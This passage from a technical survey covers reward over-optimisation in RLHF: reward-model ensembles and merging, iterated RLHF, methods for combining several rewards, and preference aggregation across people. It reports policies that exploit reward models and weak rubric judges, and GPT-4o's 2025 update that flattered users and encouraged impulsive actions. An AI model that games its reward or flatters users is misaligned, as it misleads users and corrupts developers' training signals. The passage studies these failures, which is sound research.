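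The researchers connect this to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy's responses far from that data.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also share errors that come from it. If its internal representation barely distinguishes a sound argument from a confident but faulty one, fine-tuning with a new seed is unlikely to separate them. For example, suppose true reward has a variance of 1 and each model's error also has a variance of 1, with 0.4 from the preference data, 0.3 from pretraining and 0.3 from the fine-tuning seed. If five models share both data and pretraining, true reward accounts for 57 per cent of the variance in their average score. With separate pretraining, the share rises to 66 per cent. Adding more models trained on the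 same preference data cannot raise it above 71 per cent.

Some shared errors come from the annotators. If annotators prefer flattering answers, every reward model that accurately predicts their preferences will reward flattery. The spread of scores can't be used to detect this error, because it measures only how much the models disagree.

Training against an ensemble also selects for errors that its members share. Averaging cancels many individual errors, and a variance penalty steers the policy away from responses that the members score differently, so the exploits that still earn high reward are those that the members score similarly. Low disagreement at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are accurate.

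### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring every response with five large models takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, much as *Rewarded soups* does with policies. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than any one of its members. The members derive from the same pretrained model but differ in data order, in settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes in the fine-tuning checkpoint they start from.

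Merging also gives less weight than score averaging to features that only some training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that a run learns with probability p has a weight proportional to p in the average of many models' scores, but proportional to p² in the merged model, because both layers must contain the feature. A quirk that appears in a fifth of runs has a weight of 0.2 under score averaging and 0.04 after merging. A feature that every run learns has a weight of 1 under both methods, so merging does not reduce a length bias that all the members acquire.

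The experiments fit the first part of this account. When Ramé and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging the reward models' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on a merged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. The PaLM model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, so any bias in its labels would also have affected its verdicts.

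Merging more models delayed the collapse of the score given by a larger reward model, but did not prevent it. Merging ten models delayed it longer than merging six but did not raise the peak score, possibly because the additional four were less accurate. Merging two models did better than averaging the scores of two, but this comparison is limited because cost kept the score-averaging ensembles to two members.

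Merging reward models, like merging policies, relies on shared pretraining, so the merged models can't differ in pretraining, which was the source of diversity that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduce the computing resources needed further by sharing almost the whole network. Their reward model has one body and three linear output layers, and its reward is the lowest of the three outputs. With 1.3 billion parameters, it led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models, using less memory and training time, and to less over-optimisation than a single model.

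That result may have arisen because three output layers supply enough diversity, or because the three separate models, which shared their pretraining, supplied little more. Ahmed and colleagues used only three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an earlier study of summarisation in which disagreement between such output layers was only weakly related to the model's error.

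Another design uses LoRA to give each ensemble member its own small set of trainable matrices inside a shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging the specialised parts of a single reward model, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better than ensembles of output layers. This would make sense if members need to differ in how they represent a response as well as in how they score it.

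### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Developers can correct shared errors more directly by collecting comparisons of the responses that exploit them. In iterated RLHF, they train a policy, collect new comparisons of its responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 and 160 million, and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and PPO ran with a very weak penalty of β = 0.0001.

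Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances however the researchers combined the data, provided they restarted the policy from its original version. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

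The choice of which comparisons to train on mattered most. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far gave higher gold scores than training it on only the latest ones or on a fixed-size sample, especially between 50 and 200 nats. However, training on all of them takes more compute with every round.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective. With the smaller models, averaging either their scores or their parameters did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone, possibly because the earlier models had not been trained on responses from the newer policies. If three earlier models overrate a response by 1 and the latest scores it correctly, the mean of the four scores is 0.75 too high. Taking the minimum would remove this error if the models' scores have a common zero.

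With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, the mean and the minimum improved more than the other methods, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of training on all the data. Wolf and colleagues conclude that more capable reward models gain more from being combined. But they tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so the experiment does not establish how far the trend continues.

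The average scores also did not reflect all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions became more similar at first, then diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point. This happened even in later rounds, where the averages were close.

A better reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies allowed steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it discarded what the policy had learned in earlier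 rounds.

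## What goes wrong when the combined rewards score different qualities?

Unlike the members of an ensemble, rewards for different qualities, such as style and accuracy, can score the same response differently without any of them being wrong. A policy can raise the total by improving one quality while neglecting or damaging another, even if every reward measures its quality perfectly.

### The most variable reward gets most of the optimisation

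Suppose the combined reward is a style score plus an accuracy score. Under the reference policy the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The KL-regularised optimum raises each score by its variance divided by β, so style rises by 9/β and accuracy by 1/β. The KL divergence is 5/β² nats, and style accounts for nine tenths of it. For both scores to rise by the same amount, the developer would have to weight accuracy nine times as heavily as style. If much of the variance in the style score is noise, a large part of the increase in that score is error.

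If the scores are correlated, each one changes by its covariance with the total, divided by β. If more polished responses tend to contain more mistakes, and the correlation between style and accuracy is −0.5, style rises by 7.5/β and accuracy falls by 0.5/β, even though they have equal weight in the reward. In this example, accuracy falls whenever the correlation is below −1/3.

For a pass-or-fail check that the reference policy passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 if the policy passes half the time and about 0.01 if it passes 1 per cent of the time. If two such checks are independent and equally weighted, the pass rate on the easier one starts to rise about 25 times as fast as the pass rate on the harder one as β falls, so the policy at first improves mainly on the easier check.

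### Setting a target for each reward

A developer can choose how far each reward should rise instead of choosing weights. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

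They first looked for what they call each reward's proxy point, the score beyond which the reward stopped tracking quality. They trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted quality against that reward. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They then used the same runs to fit a surface that predicts quality from both rewards together. This surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and they attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

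A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose quality is highest when both scores are 1 and falls with the squared distance from that point. If both scores start at 0 and training on the first also raises the second by half as much, quality peaks when the first score is 1.2, because going past 1 on the first score brings the second closer to its best value. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only one pair of rewards, so they did not measure how the proxy points move as the correlation changes. It is also possible that none of their runs reached the peak of the fitted surface.

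Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial model while requiring each expected reward to equal its proxy point. Training raises each reward's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the reward is below its target and lowers the weight while the reward is above it. A negative weight pushes the reward back down. The ideal solution is still the optimum for some weighted sum, but the targets determine the weights. In the example with independent style and accuracy scores, a target of +1 for each gives weights of 1/9 for style and 1 for accuracy at β = 1, with a divergence of 0.56 nats. The equally weighted sum needs 5 nats for the same gain in accuracy, because it also raises style by 9.

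This method scored higher on quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had picked the best fixed weights from ten runs. So did a variant that only required each reward to reach at least its target. The method with exact targets also remained more stable when they trained three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower reduced quality, and targets from the joint surface worked better than targets from the separate proxy points.

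Finding the targets requires repeated measurements of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this work by searching for the targets during a single training run, though one search settled on a local optimum. Their experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and no human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used constrained PPO with a reward model based on a language model, but with only one reward, so it did not test the method on combined rewards.

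### Normalising rewards within a group

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards up and then standardise the totals within each group of responses. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, both point out that high-variance rewards can dominate the advantage. For example, if uncorrelated style and accuracy scores have standard deviations of 3 and 1 within a group, the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with style and 0.32 with accuracy.

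Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO*. Suppose a group contains two responses, and two checks each give a reward of 0 or 1. If the first response fails both checks and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 either way, so passing both checks has no more effect on training than passing one. Larger groups lose less information, since a group with totals of 0, 1 and 2 still has three different advantages.

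GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. It then normalises these sums across the batch of prompts so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Before the batch normalisation, the advantages in the example are ±0.71 when the second response passes one check and ±1.41 when it passes both.

GDPO still loses some information. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero because their totals are equal. The researchers say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel for every response, so GDPO's advantages are also zero.

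Normalising each reward separately also gives rare outcomes a large influence. Suppose half of 16 answers are correct, and only one of the 16, which is correct, exceeds a length limit. Under GRPO, that long correct answer has the same advantage as a short wrong one, since each earns one of the two rewards. Under GDPO, before the batch step, the long correct answer has an advantage of −2.78 and a short wrong answer has −0.72, so training discourages the long correct answer more strongly than the short wrong one.

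In tests on calling software tools, one reward scored correctness from −3 to 3 and the other scored the output format as 0 or 1. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent and correct formatting of 80.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 for GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, as one would expect if the reward with the wider range dominates.

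The mathematics tests gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to meet the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. With a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect, because short wrong answers then earned nothing. The table gives DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on the 2024 AIME contest.

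| Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods left the model less accurate on this test than before training. GDPO improved the trade-off, but only the change to the reward brought accuracy above the starting point.

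### Ranking responses without adding their rewards

A developer can avoid choosing weights by ranking responses by Pareto dominance, the rule Yamashita and colleagues used in their number-labelling task. Suppose program 1 passes tests A and B, program 2 passes only C, and program 3 passes only A. Program 1 ranks above program 3 because it passes the same test and one more, but program 2 can't be ranked against either. Their method gives each response a score of β log(π/π_ref), as DPO does, and uses the Plackett–Luce model to turn the scores into probabilities of complete rankings. Training then increases the total probability of the rankings that place program 1 above program 3, wherever program 2 comes.

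They compared this method with GRPO and GDPO on MBPP, a set of short programming problems with three tests each, and on IFM5, where a prompt contains up to five instructions. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed every check, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | IFM5, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 27.1 |
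| GRPO, reward only if all checks pass | 41.5 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, fraction of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 57.1 |
| GDPO | 36.5 | 66.6 | 56.8 |
| Pareto ranking | 44.7 | 67.9 | 61.3 |

Pareto ranking came first in all three tests, though its lead on MBPP with the larger model was not much bigger than the variation between runs. GDPO did no better than GRPO with the fraction of checks passed, so its earlier advantage did not carry over to every set of rewards. On IFM5, applying ordinary DPO to the same Pareto comparisons gave 61.0 per cent, which suggests most of the gain there came from the comparisons and not from how the method combines them.

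Avoiding weights does not ensure that every quality improves equally. On mathematics problems with added instructions, Qwen3-0.6B, answering without a separate reasoning stage, followed every instruction in 81.4 per cent of cases after Pareto ranking and 55.7 per cent after all-or-nothing GRPO. It solved fewer of the problems after Pareto ranking, 26.9 per cent compared with 31.4 per cent after GRPO. The share of answers that both solved the problem and followed every instruction was nearly the same, at 21.4 per cent after Pareto ranking and 20.2 per cent after GRPO.

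Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a group in which no response dominates another gives no training signal. This becomes more likely as the number of checks grows. If a response passes each check independently with probability 0.5, one of two responses dominates the other 59 per cent of the time with three checks, 11 per cent with ten and 0.6 per cent with 20. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so with 20 checks most groups would contain no usable comparison. Real checks often pass or fail together, which makes dominance more common.

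### Exploiting a rubric

The checks in these coding tests are programs, but with a rubric a language model judges each criterion, so a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both domains.

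Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

A rising share of false credits does not by itself show exploitation, because the share also rises if genuine improvements run out. If false credits stay at 40 per checkpoint while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20, the share rises from 40 to 67 per cent. But other measurements also point to exploitation. The weaker judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter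 of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

In 36 per cent of the judges' false credits, the response met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related but different claim. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

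Using a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their overall quality score was 1.02 points lower.

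Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 per cent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or that ruled out unwanted content. A quality with no weight in the reward still changes under optimisation if it is correlated with the total reward. In the normal example, if the reward is the style score alone and its correlation with accuracy is −0.3, accuracy falls by 0.9/β. In the study, longer responses earned more credit for content and contained more false claims, which fits this account. The researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics to test whether the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each configuration only once and used language models to measure quality.

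Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline with newer models in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then evaluated it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge. On a harder version of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. In a similar test on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

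Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that a policy could not earn credit for the same criterion every time. Leaving out half raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine. The peak scores changed little, so the method mainly preserved earlier gains, and it cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks.

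### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

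OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models with a weighted combination of reward signals that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses.

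Adding a reward can leave the effects of the others unchanged. In the example with independent scores, accuracy rises by 1/β whether or not the developer adds style to the sum. A new reward weakens an existing one if the two favour opposite responses, or if the developer lowers the old weights or normalises the total. OpenAI does not say which of these happened and gives no weights or scales.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but small effects can add up to a large change in behaviour. In an invented example, the primary reward subtracts 1 point from flattering responses, and two new signals each add 0.6. With only one of the new signals, flattery still loses 0.4 points, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy makes the odds of a flattering response about 3,000 times lower than under the reference policy. With both, flattery gains 0.2 points, and the odds are about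 55 times higher than under the reference policy.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Those user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing a bias in that reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

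The sycophantic behaviour, the added signal and the missed warnings are facts that OpenAI reports about its own product, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, says that each change "may have played a part", and describes the ratings as "likely" to have amplified the shift. It doesn't report retraining the model without the feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than the other changes.

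## What goes wrong when the combined rewards stand for different people?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them. The model receives the prompt and the responses but no information about who chose between them, so it must give a single score to a response that some people like and others dislike. The fitting procedure therefore determines how that score combines their preferences.

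In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to enough pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, where utility is what a response is worth to one person. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to b by 0.1, 40 per cent prefer b to a by 1, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. Response a wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward, but b's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students.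 Training on these users' comparisons removes information that matters little to the majority but that the minority badly needs.

The outcome depends on how consistently people choose. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, people who slightly prefer response a choose it only 52 per cent of the time, while people who strongly prefer response b choose it 73 per cent of the time. Response b then wins 58 per cent of comparisons. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strong preferences are. If every preference were 20 times as strong, people would choose more consistently, and response a would win 53 per cent of comparisons.

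Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, under a mild further condition, the two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The same-distribution requirement fails when one response divides people much more than the others do.

With three or more responses, Borda count can favour one that few people want most. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths:

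| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons and ranks first, although it has the lowest average reward.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can also rank another response above one that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose three of five people rank a above b above c, the other two rank b above c above a, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. Response a beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it averages 60 per cent of the vote. Response b gets 40 per cent against a and 100 per cent against c, so it averages 70 per cent and ranks first.

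Because the average runs over the alternatives in the data, the ranking also depends on which responses developers choose to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the first two, and collecting more data from the same source would not correct this. They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. When they used rewards estimated for three political groups, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was no group's first choice, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed Borda count's top answer.

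### How optimisation enlarges a majority

A reward model that predicts people's votes perfectly can still produce a policy that ignores many of them. For a 60:40 vote, which gives a reward difference of ln 1.5, the odds of a under the KL-regularised optimum are

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

With an even reference and β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1, so the policy chooses answer *a* 98 per cent of the time. With a 51:49 vote, it chooses *a* 60 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01.

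Whether this is a fault depends on why the vote was split. The same reward model could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers a and sometimes chooses b by mistake, or from one in which 40 per cent of people firmly prefer b. Always answering a suits everyone in the first population, but it almost never gives that 40 per cent of the second what they want.

The reference policy can distort the result further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that at β = 1 the optimal policy reproduces the vote only if the reference gives both responses the same probability. With an extremely lopsided reference, the policy gives one answer almost every time, which they call preference collapse. That answer can even be the one most people reject. If the reference favours b by 99 to 1 and people prefer a by 60 to 40,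 the policy answers a only 1.5 per cent of the time.

Lopsided references seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's preference for one over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because longer responses tend to have much lower probabilities.

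### Should a policy match the population's shares?

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the policy maximises E_π[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]. The optimum is e^r rescaled to sum to 1, by the same derivation as before with an even reference and β = 1. A 60:40 vote then gives a 60:40 policy. They prove that the only other penalties on a response's probability with this property are variants that add terms with no effect on the optimum.

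The method fails if developers apply it to all possible strings, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and the bonus spreads probability over them. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,300, compared with 7 under the ordinary penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability of a token, so higher values mean less predictable text. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty for responses that are unlikely under the reference policy and use the bonus only for the rest.

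They tested this version by comparing the policy's relative preference between two sampled responses with the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, the average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57, while the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. The models are small and old by current standards, and the test measured agreement with a reward model rather than with people's votes.

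It is debatable whether a policy should match the population's shares. If 60 per cent of users prefer *a* and the policy gives *a* 60 per cent of the time regardless of who is asking, a user has a 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 chance of getting the response they prefer. Always giving *a* would satisfy 60 per cent of users. In the earlier example, where the minority cares ten times as much, always giving *b* would produce the highest average utility. On a factual question, matching would reproduce popular mistakes, and Xiao and colleagues ask for it only where there is no single correct answer.

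The shares also depend on whether different wordings of the same answer count as separate responses. If b has three equally good wordings and a has one, the rescaled weights are 1.5 for a and 1 for each wording of b, so a's share drops from 60 to 33 per cent even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Matching has a clearer advantage across many conversations on matters of taste, where it lets less popular answers still appear, than when users need to know the split itself. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and wants to know how many customers prefer each. A single response that states the percentages would serve the chain better than a random draw.

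### Choosing a rule deliberately

Developers who have a separate reward for each person can choose how to combine them. A utilitarian rule maximises the sum, Nash's rule maximises the product, and the worst-off rule maximises the lowest reward. The three can select different responses from the same scores:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
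| b | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | **21** | 3.5 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule accepts any loss to person 2 if person 1 gains more. Nash's rule compares proportional changes, so it rejects a move from b to a, which multiplies person 1's reward by 1.7 but divides person 2's by 3.5. The worst-off rule gives up 2 points of person 1's reward to gain half a point for person 2. *MaxMin-RLHF* applies this rule to groups of people. According to Park and colleagues, another theoretical paper, *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024), favours rules whose choice does not depend on the scale of the rewards, including Nash's.

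The soft-minimum family of Park and colleagues, (1/α) · log[(1/N) Σ_i e^(α·r_i)], covers the range between the utilitarian and worst-off rules. In the table, α = 0 selects a, α = −1 selects b and α = −2 selects c. The six axioms behind the family, in their usual form, are:

- Monotonicity: raising one person's reward never makes a response rank lower.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which person has which reward.
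- Continuity: small changes in rewards cause only small changes in the combined score.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who are indifferent between two responses do not affect which ranks higher.
- Translation independence: adding the same constant to everyone's rewards changes no ranking.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not make an outcome worse.

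The formula violates the Pigou–Dalton principle when α is positive. At α = 1, rewards of 2 and 0 combine to 1.43, while rewards of 1 and 1 combine to 1.

When people state probabilities instead of choosing, Park and colleagues pool them for each answer y as [Σ_i P_i(y)^α]^(1/α), rescaled to sum to 1, and use the geometric mean at α = 0. They say this matches combining the rewards under the Plackett–Luce model, provided only that everyone's rewards share a lower bound. That condition is not enough when α is not 0. Suppose two people give answer a rewards of 2 and 0, and both give answer b a reward of 0. At α = 1, the probability of answer a is 81 per cent if we combine the rewards and 69 per cent if we pool the probabilities. The two methods agree if the sum of e^r over the answers is the same for each person, so pooling probabilities implicitly sets the zero point of each person's rewards.

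Shirali and colleagues argue for the mean because the other rules depend on these zeros. They require a rule to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that would produce the observed preferences. Under weak assumptions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) satisfy this, which excludes both the worst-off rule and Nash's product. They then choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a special justification. The argument shows which rules comparisons can support, but not that a sum is fair. A developer with good reason to protect the worst-off could still do so by setting the zeros on grounds other than comparisons.

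### Raters who misreport

Raters who know the rule may gain by answering untruthfully. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known for this weakness. In the example with five people, b ranked first because everyone preferred it to c. If the three people who favour a pretend to prefer c to b, b's average falls from 70 to 40 per cent and a ranks first.

Park and colleagues show that one rater can also manipulate a worst-off rule for pooling probabilities, which takes the lowest probability any rater gives each answer and rescales these to sum to 1. Suppose one rater believes two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others give them 0.2 and 0.8. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. If the lone rater instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest values become 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, the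 lone rater's true opinion. The result is the same however many other raters there are.

Their remedy is to charge raters for their effect on others, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each rater's loss is the distance between their true opinion and the pooled one, plus a payment. The payment is the other raters' total distance from the pooled opinion, minus what that total would be if developers left out this rater's report.

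For example, suppose two raters hold opinions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) over two answers, and their reports are pooled by the geometric mean. Each rater's total loss is the KL divergence of the pooled opinion from their own, plus a payment. If both are truthful, the pooled probability of the first answer is 0.38, and the first rater has a divergence of 0.10 and a payment of 0.09. If the first rater instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the pooled probability rises to 0.56 and the divergence falls to 0.003, but the payment rises to 0.31. The misreport therefore increases the first rater's total loss from 0.18 to 0.32.

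Park and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is each rater's best choice whatever the others report, and that the pooled opinion minimises the total distance. With suitable distances, this produces the pooling family that Park and colleagues propose. The proof assumes that the distance exactly matches how raters value the pooled opinion, and that they weigh this against money at a known rate. Developers would also have to charge raters or adjust their pay individually. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the cost through taxes, or a company could build it into what it pays.

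### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Combining individual rewards requires knowing them, and pooled comparisons often don't provide enough information to work them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher average utility. Their proof assumes that people choose without error. In 2025, Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry, whenever there are at least two responses and two types of people.

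In one hypothetical population, 10 per cent of people prefer a to b by 5 units of utility, and the rest prefer b by 0.22. A second population is the same with a and b swapped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both populations choose a half the time, to within rounding. But a has the higher average utility in the first population, by 0.30, and b has it in the second by the same amount. If developers collect only one anonymous choice per person, no method can tell these populations apart.

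Linking several choices by the same person helps distinguish the populations, provided those choices are independent. Two choices per person are not enough in this example, because the same share of people choose a both times in each population. With three choices, 17.7 per cent of people in the first population choose a every time and 15.4 per cent choose b every time. These percentages are reversed in the second population.

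In general, two choices per person can reveal how much people's preferences vary, and Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO approximately. When every type of user labels each pair, they can construct a loss that converges to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If ten types each chose at random, they would agree on only 0.2 per cent of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss that trains the policy directly must discard the other pairs to converge correctly. They conclude that using the data efficiently requires separate reward models, which take extra training and storage.

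A reward model can help identify responses that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested these on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the models the criterion used. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One of the new models did so on 13 per cent when responses were compared by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The impossibility result still prevents such a model from always recovering average utilities.

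### How much average utility can a method lose?

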